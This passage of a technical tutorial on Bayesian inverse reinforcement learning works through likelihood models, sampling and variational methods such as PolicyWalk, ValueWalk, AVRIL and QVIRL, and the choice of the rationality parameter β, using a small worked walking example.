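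Two axioms about menus (the sets of actions available in a state) fill the gap. One requires that improving an action never lower the menu's value. The other, which Pitis calls Value IIA (independence of irrelevant alternatives), requires that the probability of an action depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it.

The proof builds menus one action at a time. Let f(p) be the value a menu loses when we remove an action the agent takes with probability p. We can build a three-action menu in different orders, and its value must be the same each time. Together with the softmax formula, this implies f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p). Adding up the contributions gives the log-sum-exp, and substituting that into the Bellman relation gives the soft Bellman equation.

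In the walk, the person at B takes Loop with probability 0.117, so the formula predicts that closing Loop will lower the value of B by −log(0.883), or 0.12. The soft value does fall by this amount, from −2.86 to −2.98. With a hard maximum, closing either Loop or Cut leaves the value of B unchanged, although the softmax person takes Loop seven times as often as Cut. A softmax over Q* therefore meets the requirements on choice but breaks Value IIA, so the full set of axioms does not support it.

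Pitis interprets the difference between the soft and hard Bellman equations as a design decision about whether the agent values its own ability to choose. The entropy term is an option premium, so the 0.44 at B is what the agent would give up to make the choice itself rather than leave it to a lottery with the same odds. Pitis acknowledges that much of the argument depends on Value IIA, which is a strong assumption, and that the theory assumes choosing has value. The theory is a standard for designing agents, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular walker cares about having options.

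An experiment could distinguish soft Q from Q* by changing the options at one junction and observing the choice at the junction before it. Suppose the walker has the rival weights and someone fences off Cut. Under soft Q, the probability of Round at S falls from 44 to 29 per cent, because B has one fewer option. Under Q*, it stays at 27 per cent, because Continue is as good as Cut was.

### The trouble with near-copies

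All three models double-count an action that is listed twice, because they assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the relative probability of two options does not depend on what else is available. If a map lists Direct twice, a softmax over Q* lowers the probability of Round at S from 0.953 to 0.909. A learner with this map who sees the walker take Round 95 per cent of the time will estimate the weight on mud as about −5.7 instead of −5.

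Soft Q-values also spread the error to earlier choices. If the map lists Cut twice, the predictions of a softmax over Q* change only at B. Under soft Q, the extra listing raises the value of B, so the predicted probability that a walker with the rival weights takes Round goes from 44 to 54 per cent. The whole-trajectory model has the same error, because it counts one more route through B.

Near-identical trajectories are unavoidable in continuous motion, because a robot arm can move between two points along infinitely many slightly different paths. Some regions contain far more of these paths than others. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) shows how this skews inference. The learner draws too weak a conclusion from a demonstration that lies among many similar trajectories, because the softmax denominator then includes many good alternatives, and too strong a conclusion from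 one in a sparse region.

LESS corrects this by dividing each trajectory's exponential weight by a measure of how many trajectories have similar features. Two copies of Direct would each count half, which restores the original probabilities. For near-copies, the reduction depends on how close their features are.

An experiment tested the idea on 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. One group saw a grid with two equally long routes around an obstacle, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other group saw the same grid with two more right-hand routes of the same length. The ordinary softmax predicts that the share going left would drop to 23 per cent, while LESS predicts that it would stay at 47.5. Of the 37 people in this group, 41 per cent went left, which differs significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction. This is good evidence that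 people do not treat similar routes as separate options, but the sample is too small to rule out that the extra routes had some effect.

The evidence for LESS in reward inference is more mixed. In simulations, each model inferred the reward better when it had also generated the demonstrations, so the benefit depends on whether people behave as LESS assumes. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. They estimated the denominator from random samples of trajectories and checked how much the inferred reward changed from sample to sample. For a task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, the inferred reward varied less under LESS with samples of 10 to 100 trajectories, but LESS had no advantage at 300. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the reward varied less under the ordinary softmax. LESS also needs a list of features that captures which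 trajectories people regard as similar, including features that do not affect the reward, such as which side of an obstacle a route passes on.

Pitis recommends a different fix, the nested logit from economics. The modeller sorts similar actions into groups, and the person first picks a group and then an action within it, each by a softmax with its own β. If β is high within the group, a group with two copies of Direct has hardly more value than a group with one. The nested logit suits a short list of actions that the modeller can sort by hand, while LESS suits a continuous range of actions.

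The axiom is reasonable when the options differ in ways that matter to the person, as Continue, Cut and Loop do. It is then also useful, because one can add or remove an action without re-estimating the relative appeal of the rest. Pitis suggests checking whether the ratio of two actions' probabilities changes when other actions appear or disappear.

### Which model to use

If outcomes depend on chance, Q* or soft Q is a better choice than the whole-trajectory model with chance probabilities multiplied in. Another option is to limit the choice set to things a person can actually choose.

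If transitions are deterministic, there is no discounting, and every recording is complete, soft Q and whole-trajectory return give the same likelihood, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience. Four routes are easiest to list, but for a road network the soft Bellman equation computes the same sum over routes without listing them. The whole-trajectory form is natural when people plan a motion as a unit, as they do when guiding a robot arm.

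The return can be misleading when a recording stops early. If the recording of the walk ended at B, the return so far would be −1, which looks far better than Direct's −7 only because the rest of the walk is missing. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, recommend adding the value of the last state to the return when people compare unfinished trajectories. The soft-Q model does this automatically. In the proof above, stopping the sum at B leaves the term Vsoft(B), which gives the correct probability of Round, 0.959.

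Marklund and Van Roy also show why the learner should compute values from the person's beliefs about the world. In their example, someone wrongly believes that walking off the left edge of a grid leads to a treasure on the right. A learner that interprets the person's preference through value gaps, and assumes they know the true map, will infer that the left edge is itself rewarding. The Q* likelihood also depends on value gaps, so it can lead to the same error.

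The choice between Q* and soft Q matters most when β is low and many later options are nearly as good as each other. Soft Q is better if the variation in behaviour probably reflects reasons that the recording leaves out, such as traffic that a driver could see. Q* is better if the variation looks like occasional slips by someone who knows the best way, or if the list of later actions is arbitrary, because Q* ignores how many there are. When neither description clearly fits, it makes sense to compute the likelihood both ways. On the walk, the true weights have a higher likelihood than the rival weights under both models, and the difference in margin is a fair measure of how far to trust the figure of 6.6.

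## Computing the reward: gradients, sampling and variational methods

Whichever values go into the softmax, the learner has to recompute them for every candidate w. On the walk, this means working out five Q-values by hand, but in a larger problem it means solving a full planning problem for each candidate. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) points out that training a deep Q-network, a neural network that approximates Q-values, easily takes hours, and that a sampling algorithm would have to repeat the training thousands of times. Most of the methods below are meant to reduce or avoid this planning.

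### The gradient for a linear reward

Gradient ascent starts from a guess for w and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the log-likelihood fastest. To find that direction when the softmax uses Q*, let μ(s,a) be the expected feature counts from taking action a in state s and then following a policy that is optimal under the current w. Then Q*(s,a) = w·μ(s,a). A small change in w usually doesn't change the optimal policy, so the gradient of Q*(s,a) with respect to w is μ(s,a), except at weights where two later actions tie for best. Choi and Kim proved that Q* is differentiable almost everywhere, and at a tie the learner can use the feature counts of either policy.

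Each recorded choice adds βQ*(s,a) − log Σ exp(βQ*(s,b)) to the log-likelihood. The derivative of the second term is an average of the counts μ(s,b), weighted by the softmax probabilities. The gradient is therefore

The gradient of the log-likelihood is ∇ log L(w) = β Σ [ μ(sₜ,aₜ) − Σ π(b|sₜ,w) μ(sₜ,b) ], where the outer sum is over steps t and the inner sum is over actions b.

The gradient of the log-likelihood is β times the difference between the feature counts of the action taken and their softmax average over all the actions, summed over the recording. A feature's weight goes up if the person's choices lead to more of that feature than the model predicted.

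Suppose the current guess is w = (−1,−2) and β = 1. At B, Continue, Cut and Loop are worth −3, −4 and −5, so their softmax probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At S, Direct and Round are both worth −4, so each has a probability of 50 per cent.

| Choice | Counts of the action taken | Softmax average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round at S | (4,0) | (3,0.5) | (1,−0.5) |
| Continue at B | (3,0) | (2.94,0.24) | (0.06,−0.24) |

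The gradient is the sum of the differences, about (1.06, −0.74). The weight on steps rises towards zero, so the step penalty shrinks, and the weight on mud falls, so the mud penalty grows. Adding half the gradient to the weights gives w = (−0.47, −2.37). The probability of Round rises from 50 to 81 per cent, while that of Continue falls from 67 to 65 per cent because Loop's extra steps are now penalised less. The likelihood of the demonstration rises from 0.33 to 0.52. The learner must solve for Q* again before the next update.

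Gradient ascent would never converge on this walk. Round and Continue are the only best actions under the true weights, so multiplying those weights by ever larger numbers pushes the likelihood towards 1 without reaching it. The learner has to fix the length of w or add a prior that favours small weights.

The whole-trajectory model has a simpler gradient, which is β times the difference between the demonstration's feature counts and the expected counts over all trajectories under the model. At the same guess, the gradient is (0.84, −0.55). The expected counts depend on w, so each step still requires solving the planning problem again.

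### Why the ascent can stop too early

A function is concave if its value midway between two points is never below the average of its values at those points. A concave function has no lower peaks where gradient ascent could get stuck. The log-likelihood is concave in w for the whole-trajectory softmax in deterministic problems, but not in general when the softmax uses Q*. We can see the difference in the walk by holding the weight on steps at −1 and varying the weight on mud.

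| Weight on mud | Log-likelihood with Q* | Log-likelihood with whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.66 | −2.42 |
| −1 | −2.07 | −1.58 |
| −2 | −1.10 | −0.92 |

The middle value is below the average of the top and bottom rows with Q* (average −1.88) and above it with whole trajectories (average −1.67).

This is because a trajectory's return is linear in w, while Q* is a maximum over policies. The log of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex, so subtracting it from a linear function gives a concave one. Choi and Kim proved that Q* is convex in the reward. The Q* log-likelihood is therefore one convex function minus another, which may be neither convex nor concave. The soft Q log-likelihood is concave whenever it matches the whole-trajectory one.

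On the walk, the bend comes from a change in the best action at B. If the weight on mud is between 0 and −1, the best action after Round is Cut, which goes through mud anyway. Choosing Round is then no evidence about the mud weight, so the choice at S contributes nothing to the gradient with respect to that weight. Below −1, the best action after Round is Continue, and choosing Round becomes evidence of avoiding mud. A practitioner who uses Q* should start the ascent from several guesses and keep the best result.

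### PolicyWalk: sampling rewards

Gradient ascent returns one w. Ramachandran and Amir wanted the whole posterior, which they approximated with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each region of the space of rewards in proportion to its posterior probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

1. Pick a starting reward on a grid and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring grid point at random.
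3. Compute the current policy's Q-values under the proposed reward. If another action now beats the policy's choice in some state, update the policy, starting from the old one.
4. Divide the posterior probability of the proposed reward by that of the current one. Move with that probability, or always if the ratio is above 1, and otherwise stay. Record the position and return to step 2.

The normalising constant in Bayes' theorem cancels in the ratio in step 4, but each candidate's softmax denominators must be kept. Step 3 saves planning because neighbouring rewards usually share an optimal policy, and the Q-values of a fixed policy are linear in the reward. Suppose the walk is at (−1,−2) and the proposal is (−1,−3). Round and then Continue is still optimal, so no new planning is needed. The likelihood is 0.58 at the proposal and 0.33 at the current point, so with a flat prior the algorithm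 always accepts the move. It would accept the reverse move 58 per cent of the time.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that with a uniform prior, the number of sampling steps needed grows only with the square of the number of states N, if the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. This condition limits the result, although they considered it harmless because one can rescale the rewards afterwards. The likelihood depends on β times the reward, so shrinking the rewards changes the posterior unless β grows to match, and a larger β weakens the bound. The guarantee therefore covers demonstrators who look increasingly random as the problem grows. For a careful demonstrator in a large problem, practitioners have to check convergence empirically, for instance by comparing several chains.

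### The mean or the peak

Ramachandran and Amir summarised the samples by their mean, which minimises the expected squared error in the reward. A fixed policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so its average return over the posterior equals its return under the mean reward. The best policy for the mean reward therefore has the highest average return over the posterior, and finding it requires solving only one more planning problem.

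Choi and Kim prefer the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward, the peak of the posterior. They find it by gradient ascent on the log-likelihood plus the log prior. To reduce planning, their algorithm stores each optimal policy it finds, along with the linear inequalities that describe every reward for which that policy is optimal. It reuses the policy when a new reward satisfies those inequalities.

They argue against the posterior mean with an example, a chain of five states in which one action drifts right and the other returns to the left end. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end, so drifting right is best everywhere, and the demonstrator does so in every state. The best policy for the posterior mean went left in the first state even with a prior centred on the true reward, and in the first two states with a uniform prior. The MAP reward gave the correct policy with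 both priors.

This is consistent with the result about averages. With a finite β, the posterior keeps some weight on rewards under which the demonstrated actions were mistakes, and those rewards shift the posterior mean. Choi and Kim compared the MAP reward with the mean in gridworlds, using ten demonstrations of 50 steps and the correct Gaussian prior. With 36 weights to learn, the policy from the MAP reward fell 0.16 short of the expert's value, and the policy from the mean fell 2.21 short. With 144 weights, the shortfalls were 0.45 and 0.54. With a uniform prior, the mean did better in one of four comparisons, so neither the MAP reward nor the mean is reliably better. Ramachandran and Amir object to using the peak because a posterior over rewards often has several peaks, and one may represent the rest poorly.

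### Working backwards from Q-values

Going from a reward to its Q-values takes planning, but the reverse takes only a subtraction. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ E[max Q*(s′,a′)], with the maximum over actions a′ and the expectation over next states s′.

On the walk under the true weights, Round has a Q-value of −4 and the best action at B has a Q-value of −3. The reward for Round is therefore −4 − (−3) = −1, the same as for one dry step.

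With enough data, the learner can calculate differences in Q-value from how often the person takes each action. If a person with β = 1 passes B a thousand times and takes Continue 867 times and Loop 117 times, the two Q-values differ by log(867/117), or about 2, which is the penalty for Loop's two extra steps. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, turned this into an algorithm that works backwards from the final states and solves a small set of linear equations at each state.

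Kalweit and colleagues tested their algorithm on a 32 × 32 grid scattered with coloured objects, using 1.7 million recorded transitions. It took about two minutes, compared with eight hours for maximum-entropy IRL, and its policy fell 0.09 short of the true value, compared with 11.58 for maximum-entropy IRL. In another comparison, it needed more than 256 demonstrations to beat both maximum-entropy methods, because frequencies are unreliable when data are scarce. The algorithm recovers one reward that explains the behaviour. Kalweit and colleagues call this the true reward, but adding a constant to every reward in a state gives another solution to their equations.

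ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same reversal to Bayesian sampling. It proposes a Q-value for every state and action, computes the rewards by subtraction, then scores the rewards under the prior and the Q-values under the softmax likelihood. Because the prior is over rewards but the random walk is over Q-values, the score must also include a determinant that corrects for the change of variables. In practice, omitting the determinant made little difference to the samples. The calculation is differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the posterior to propose candidates that are far from the current sample but still probable.

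Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk and with a version of PolicyWalk that also used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They measured the time per effective sample, meaning the time to gain as much information as one independent draw would give, because successive samples resemble each other.

| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
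| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

At 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as the original PolicyWalk. The better sampler accounts for a factor of about 13, and working with Q-values accounts for the remaining factor of 24. On the smallest grid, statistical tests found no difference between the two methods' posteriors, so the speedup did not reduce accuracy there.

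ValueWalk suits problems where each state or action has its own reward. The walk has five Q-values but only two weights, and most sets of five Q-values imply rewards that no pair of weights could produce. A learner whose reward depends on only a few features would do better to sample w directly. ValueWalk also remains slow on continuous problems. It took between 2 and 19 hours on three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft, while Chan and van der Schaar's method took one to five minutes. However, ValueWalk approached expert performance with fewer demonstrations.

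Mandyam and colleagues avoid Q-values. Their method, KD-BIRL, needs expert demonstrations from earlier tasks with known rewards. It uses kernel density estimation to score a candidate reward, checking whether experts in earlier tasks with similar rewards visited states and took actions similar to those in the new demonstrations, and giving closer matches more weight. They proved that the posterior concentrates on rewards that produce the same behaviour as the true one as both the old and the new demonstrations grow in number, provided the old rewards cover the range of possibilities.

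Kernel density estimates get worse quickly as the number of unknowns rises. With 25 separate rewards in a 5 × 5 grid, KD-BIRL found the goal but got some other states wrong. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, Mandyam and colleagues first compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features. With fewer than 1,000 recorded decisions from the new task, KD-BIRL did at least as well as Chan and van der Schaar's method. KD-BIRL is a reasonable choice for a hospital that already knows what many of its clinicians were aiming for, but most IRL problems lack this information.

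### The variational shortcut

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The learner picks a simple family of distributions, usually Gaussians, and fits the parameters to bring the distribution as close as possible to the posterior. The standard objective is the average log-likelihood under the fitted distribution minus its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior, which measures how much the two differ.

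Chan and van der Schaar's AVRIL applies variational inference to IRL. One neural network gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each state. Computing the average log-likelihood would require Q-values for every reward in that distribution, so a second network learns a single Q-function instead. A soft constraint, weighted by λ, encourages the reward implied by the Q-function, Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′), to be probable under the reward distribution. Both networks train at once, with no planning inside the loop. The method needs only recorded demonstrations, which matters in medicine, where researchers can't test half-learned policies on patients.

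Chan and van der Schaar themselves call the joint optimisation "theoretically suspect", because a Q-function belongs to one reward and cannot represent a distribution over rewards. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), which adapts AVRIL to language models, raises the related problem that Q-learning normally assumes a fixed reward, whereas here the reward changes while the Q-network trains.

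The single Q-function also removes much of the uncertainty that a posterior should contain. For one state-action pair with a standard normal prior and an implied reward of 0, the variance v of the reward distribution affects AVRIL's objective only through −(v − log v)/2 − (λ/2) log v, which is largest at v = 1 − λ. The width of the distribution therefore depends on λ, not on the number of demonstrations, and shrinks to zero as λ approaches 1. AVRIL's distribution was also sensitive to λ in experiments on a 3 × 3 gridworld, where it reverted to the prior at λ = 0.1 and collapsed almost to a point in eight of the nine states at λ = 0.5.

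### Q-based Variational IRL

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reports that gridworld experiment and proposes QVIRL, which keeps the variational approach but puts the distribution over Q* instead of over the reward. A neural network gives each state-action pair a mean, a standard deviation and a position in an abstract space. Pairs close together in that space have strongly correlated Q-values. The correlations matter because the likelihood does not change if all the Q-values in a state rise by the same amount, and because the Bellman equation links each Q-value to the Q-values of possible next states.

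The distribution over rewards then comes from the Bellman subtraction, except that the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses an approximation published by Charles Clark in 1961. For two Gaussians with means m₁ and m₂, let ω be the standard deviation of their difference and ν = (m₁ − m₂)/ω. The mean of the larger one is exactly

m₁Φ(ν) + m₂Φ(−ν) + ωφ(ν),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. A similar formula gives the variance. Clark's method treats the result as Gaussian, compares it with the third action, and continues through the list.

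Suppose a learner on the walk has mean Q-values of −3 for Continue, −3 for Cut and −5 for Loop, each with an independent standard deviation of 1. The larger of the first two Q-values is −2.44 on average, and including Loop raises the average maximum to −2.42. This is above −3 because the Q-value of whichever action is best is probably above its own mean. If Round has a mean Q-value of −4, its mean reward is −4 + 2.42 = −1.58. A simpler version of QVIRL uses only the action with the highest mean, which gives a reward of −4 + 3 = −1. Bajgar and colleagues found that the simpler version usually works well too and suggest starting with it.

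The likelihood needs a second approximation, since averaging a softmax over Gaussian Q-values has no exact formula. QVIRL uses

p(a|s) ≈ 1 / Σ exp( −β(m(a) − m(b)) / √(1 + 3β²v(a,b)/π²) ), with the sum running over all actions b,

where m is a mean and v(a,b) is the variance of the difference between the two Q-values. Uncertainty shrinks the gaps and so makes predictions less confident. With two actions, a gap of 2 and β = 1, a certain learner gives the better action 88 per cent. If the variance of the gap is 2, the figure falls to 83 per cent.

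QVIRL's training loss is the sum of −log p(a|s) over the recorded choices plus the KL divergence between the reward distribution and its prior. The standard variational objective averages the log of the likelihood, whereas QVIRL takes the log of an average, which penalises wide distributions less. The divergence is computed over every state and action in small problems, but over a sample in continuous ones, where the practitioner also has to choose the divergence's weight. The sample should include states that the expert never visited, because the network would otherwise get no training there.

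Bajgar and colleagues tested the posterior on 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds with five demonstrations of five steps each. They used 5,000 ValueWalk samples per grid as the reference and tuned λ in AVRIL's favour on separate grids. The distance in the table measures how far probability must be moved to turn a method's posterior into the reference. Coverage is the share of true rewards that fell inside the method's 90 per cent intervals. The return is scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100.

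| Method | Distance from reference | Coverage of 90% intervals | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0 | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 0.486 | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 1.704 | 52.1% | −22.2 |

QVIRL's intervals are almost exactly as wide as they should be, while AVRIL's miss nearly half the true rewards. The test conditions were favourable because the learners knew the demonstrator's β and their prior matched the distribution that generated the rewards. The table therefore shows how good the approximations are, but not how well the methods work when their assumptions are wrong.

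On Lunar Lander and a simulated highway, QVIRL reached expert-level returns with fewer demonstrations than the alternatives, but the others matched it by 15 and 3 demonstrations respectively. Each of these runs took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core. The largest tests used raw pixels from two Atari games, with 20 demonstrations each. QVIRL scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single soft Q-function. AVRIL scored −5.2 and 658. QVIRL also gave much higher probability to the expert's actions in unseen recordings, as a method that accounts for uncertainty should. Nobody can yet sample the true posterior in a problem of that size, so the evidence for QVIRL's calibration comes only from the gridworlds.

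### What a posterior buys

IQ-Learn's scores suggest that a single reward function is often enough when the goal is only to copy the expert in familiar situations. A posterior over reward functions is more useful when the learner has to estimate how reliable its inferred reward is.

In another of Bajgar and colleagues' examples, a grid square on a short cut to the goal has an unknown reward. The only demonstration takes a longer way, which is consistent with the square being either good or bad. Under QVIRL's mean reward, the short cut is worth 8.0 and the long way 5.2. If the learner instead subtracts two standard deviations from the unknown reward, which requires knowing more than the mean, the short cut falls to 2.7 and is worth less than the long way.

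Cautious policies do not always do better, however. In the 100 gridworlds, the researchers also trained policies to maximise the average return over the worst tenth of rewards in the posterior. For QVIRL, this raised that average only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and lowered the return under the true reward from 70.8 to 66.9. The tails of QVIRL's posterior seem less accurate than the centre.

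Brown and Niekum use a posterior over rewards to bound how much return a policy might lose. They sample rewards from the posterior and, for each one, subtract the policy's return from the best possible return. They then sort these losses and take a high quantile, moving up a few places to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 samples, for example, the 961st smallest loss is a 95 per cent confidence bound on the 95th percentile. They fix the total size of the reward weights because multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies the loss by ten.

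The walk is small enough to do this without sampling or rescaling. With equal priors on the true weights, the rival weights and the all-zero reward, the posterior probabilities are about 74, 11 and 15 per cent. Repeating the demonstrated route loses 1 under the rival weights and nothing under the other two, so the 95th percentile of its loss is 1. Direct loses 3 under the true weights, and the 95th percentile of its loss is 3. A learner that kept only the most probable reward would estimate a loss of 0 for the demonstrated route, with no measure of uncertainty.

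Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 gridworlds. With a single demonstration, it was at or above the true loss 98 per cent of the time and exceeded it by 0.94 on average. An earlier bound exceeded the true loss by 143 and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to become as tight. Unlike the earlier bound, Brown and Niekum's depends on a model of the demonstrator, and it often fell below the true loss when they assumed a far more rational demonstrator than the real one.

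They also ranked three driving policies after one demonstration of safe driving in which the car often changed lanes. One policy drove safely but kept to the right, one ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. A worst-case bound based only on feature counts ranked the safe policy last, because its choice of lanes differed most from the demonstration. The posterior bound ranked all three correctly, because the demonstrated choices made rewards that put more weight on lanes than on collisions improbable.

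The learner can also use a posterior to choose which demonstration to request next. Suppose the true and rival weights are equally likely and the learner can watch one more choice. It would need one bit of information to determine which weights are correct. A choice at S would provide 0.41 bits on average and a choice at B 0.24 bits, so the learner should ask the person to start at S. Active IRL methods make the same calculation across many possible starting states.

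In the gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues let each method request up to 30 short demonstrations, starting from the states expected to reveal the most about the reward. QVIRL did nearly as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests because its uncertainty barely changed with new data. On Lunar Lander, QVIRL began with one full demonstration and then requested ten-step segments, choosing their starting states from 100 candidates. It learned substantially faster than when the starting states were random.

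## Setting the rationality parameter, and what a wrong value does

Most of the methods in the last section need a value of β to start. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work usually either omits β, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixes it by rule of thumb. A good value is hard to choose because demonstrations of a single task cannot separate β from the scale of the reward.

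### Why β and the reward's scale cannot be separated

We have already seen that multiplying all the weights by ten and dividing β by ten changes no softmax probability. The reason is that rescaling the weights rescales every policy's expected return equally, so the best policy stays the best and Q* grows in proportion. Writing Q*(s,a; w) for the optimal Q-value under weights w, we get:

β × Q*(s,a; w) = Q*(s,a; βw)

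A demonstrator with rationality β and weights w behaves exactly like one with rationality 1 and weights βw. For example, a walker with β = 5 and weights (−1,−5) makes every choice with the same probability as a walker with β = 1 and weights (−5,−25), so it is impossible to tell them apart from recorded walks, however many there are. The same holds for soft Q-values and whole-trajectory returns. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows the effect in a small grid with two reward squares. A simulated demonstrator with β = 100 acts more like a perfect optimiser when both squares are worth 4 than when both are worth 1.

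β has a meaning only once the practitioner fixes the reward's scale. They can do this by fixing one weight, such as −1 per step. At β = 1, a walker then takes the best path most often, and takes a dry path that is one step longer 37 per cent as often. An analyst who knows that people choose the shorter of two such paths 73 per cent of the time can set β to log(73/27), or about 1. Fixing the step weight does not work if the person may not care about steps. Ghosal and colleagues instead fix the length of the weight vector. A prior can also set the scale, but then only the product of its width and β matters, so a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 and β = 5 gives the same predictions as one with standard deviation 5 and β = 1.

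### Too low and too high on the walk

With the two weight vectors held fixed, β controls how strongly the demonstration favours one over the other.

| β | Likelihood, true (−1,−5) | Likelihood, rival (−1,−1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.231 | 0.169 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.826 | 0.126 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.003 | 300 |

With equal priors, the same two choices make a learner 58, 87 or 99.7 per cent sure of the true weights.

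If β is set too low, the learner infers too little from each demonstration. After three identical trips, a learner with β = 1 gives the true weights odds of about 280 to 1. A learner with β = 0.1 needs eighteen trips to reach the same odds.

Setting β too high makes the learner treat the person's mistakes as preferences. Suppose the person's β is 1 and the learner sees ten trips, nine by Round and Continue and one by Round and Loop. This is typical of such a person, who takes Loop on 12 per cent of visits to B. The learner compares the true weights with (0,−5), the weights of someone who does not mind walking. A learner with β = 1 favours the true weights by about 23 to 1. A learner with β = 5 favours (0,−5) by about 22 to 1. A person with the true weights and β = 5 would take Loop only once in 22,000 visits, so the single Loop trip outweighs the evidence from the other nine.

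The second learner goes wrong because both β and the size of the weights are fixed. The weights (−0.2, −1), which it could not choose, explain the ten trips at β = 5 exactly as well as the true weights do at β = 1, and they rank every route in the same order. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that if the demonstrator follows the softmax model and the learner knows their policy exactly, assuming the wrong β does not change how the inferred reward ranks policies. A practitioner who is unsure of β should therefore let either β or the size of the weights vary.

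### What Ghosal and colleagues found

Ghosal and colleagues measured the damage a wrong value does when the scale is fixed and data are scarce. Their main environment was a 10 × 10 grid with tiles of four colours. A reward assigned a value to each colour, and the four values formed a vector of length 1. The simulated person could give demonstrations, compare two trajectories, or watch a robot's planned trajectory and choose when to stop it.

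In a calibration phase, the learner gave the person four known rewards, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and estimated β as the value that made this feedback most probable. It then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. With simulated softmax demonstrators, the average error in the estimated β was between 0.05 and 0.06.

When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1, the calibrated learner's policies lost far less reward than policies learned by assuming β = 1, and about as little as policies learned with the true β. When people were more careful than β = 1, assuming β = 1 made the inferred colour values less accurate, but the resulting behaviour was about as good. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that someone who can't estimate β well should err on the low side.

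Three propositions support this advice. The most useful one shows that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, as happened with the detour above. Another is that a learner becomes more confident as β rises, but the proof only compares β = 0 with the infinite limit. On the ten trips, a learner choosing between the true weights and (0,−5) is quite confident of the true weights at β = 1, undecided at about β = 3.5, and confident of the wrong weights at β = 5.

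According to the remaining proposition, if the person chooses optimally, the true reward maximises the likelihood whatever β the learner assumes. The proof leaves out the normaliser, and the result fails on the walk. At β = 1, with soft Q-values, the weights (−1.2, −4.96) have the same length as the true ones but give the demonstrated route a likelihood of 0.839, compared with 0.831 under the true weights. The error is harmless here because the same route is best under both sets of weights. The support for guessing low therefore comes mainly from the experiments, and guessing low still requires more data.

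Seven people in a study each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. For each reward, the researchers fitted β on data from the other four. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because a learner that assumes β = 1 for all feedback does not account for the demonstrations being less reliable. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the simulations.

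β also affects which kind of feedback is more informative, even when it is the same for both. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations provide more information at high β and comparisons at low β. A noisy demonstrator often produces a trajectory that would be about equally likely under many rewards, whereas a well-chosen comparison leaves out such options. On the walk at β = 1, the learner could ask whether the person prefers Round-Cut or Round-Loop. Neither is the best route, but the true weights favour Loop by 2 and the rival weights favour Cut by 2. If the two weight vectors are equally likely beforehand, the answer provides 0.47 bits on average, while a full demonstration under the whole-trajectory model provides 0.43. When there are many candidate rewards, a single comparison is likelier to ask about a difference that doesn't matter to the person, which gives careful demonstrations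 the advantage.

### Estimating β from data

When the person chooses among whole trajectories, the calibration method's best-fitting β is the one at which the model's average return equals the person's. If we tell someone that they lose one point per step and five more per mud cell, and they average −4.41 points per walk, their estimated β is 1. If they never make a mistake, the estimate is infinite, so the practitioner needs a prior or an upper limit. The method assumes that people pursue assigned points as carefully as their own goals. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to estimate β when it is impractical to give people a known reward.

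The alternative is to infer β together with the reward, using a prior on β and a fixed scale. Suppose that before seeing the ten trips, a learner considers β = 1 and β = 5 equally likely, and likewise the true weights and (0,−5). These two weight vectors have almost the same length, so a different β can't make up for a difference in scale. After the trips, the probability of β = 1 rises to 95 per cent, and the odds are about 11 to 1 in favour of the true weights. If the learner had known β, the odds would have been 23 to 1. Not knowing β therefore makes the learner less confident but no longer leads it to the wrong answer.

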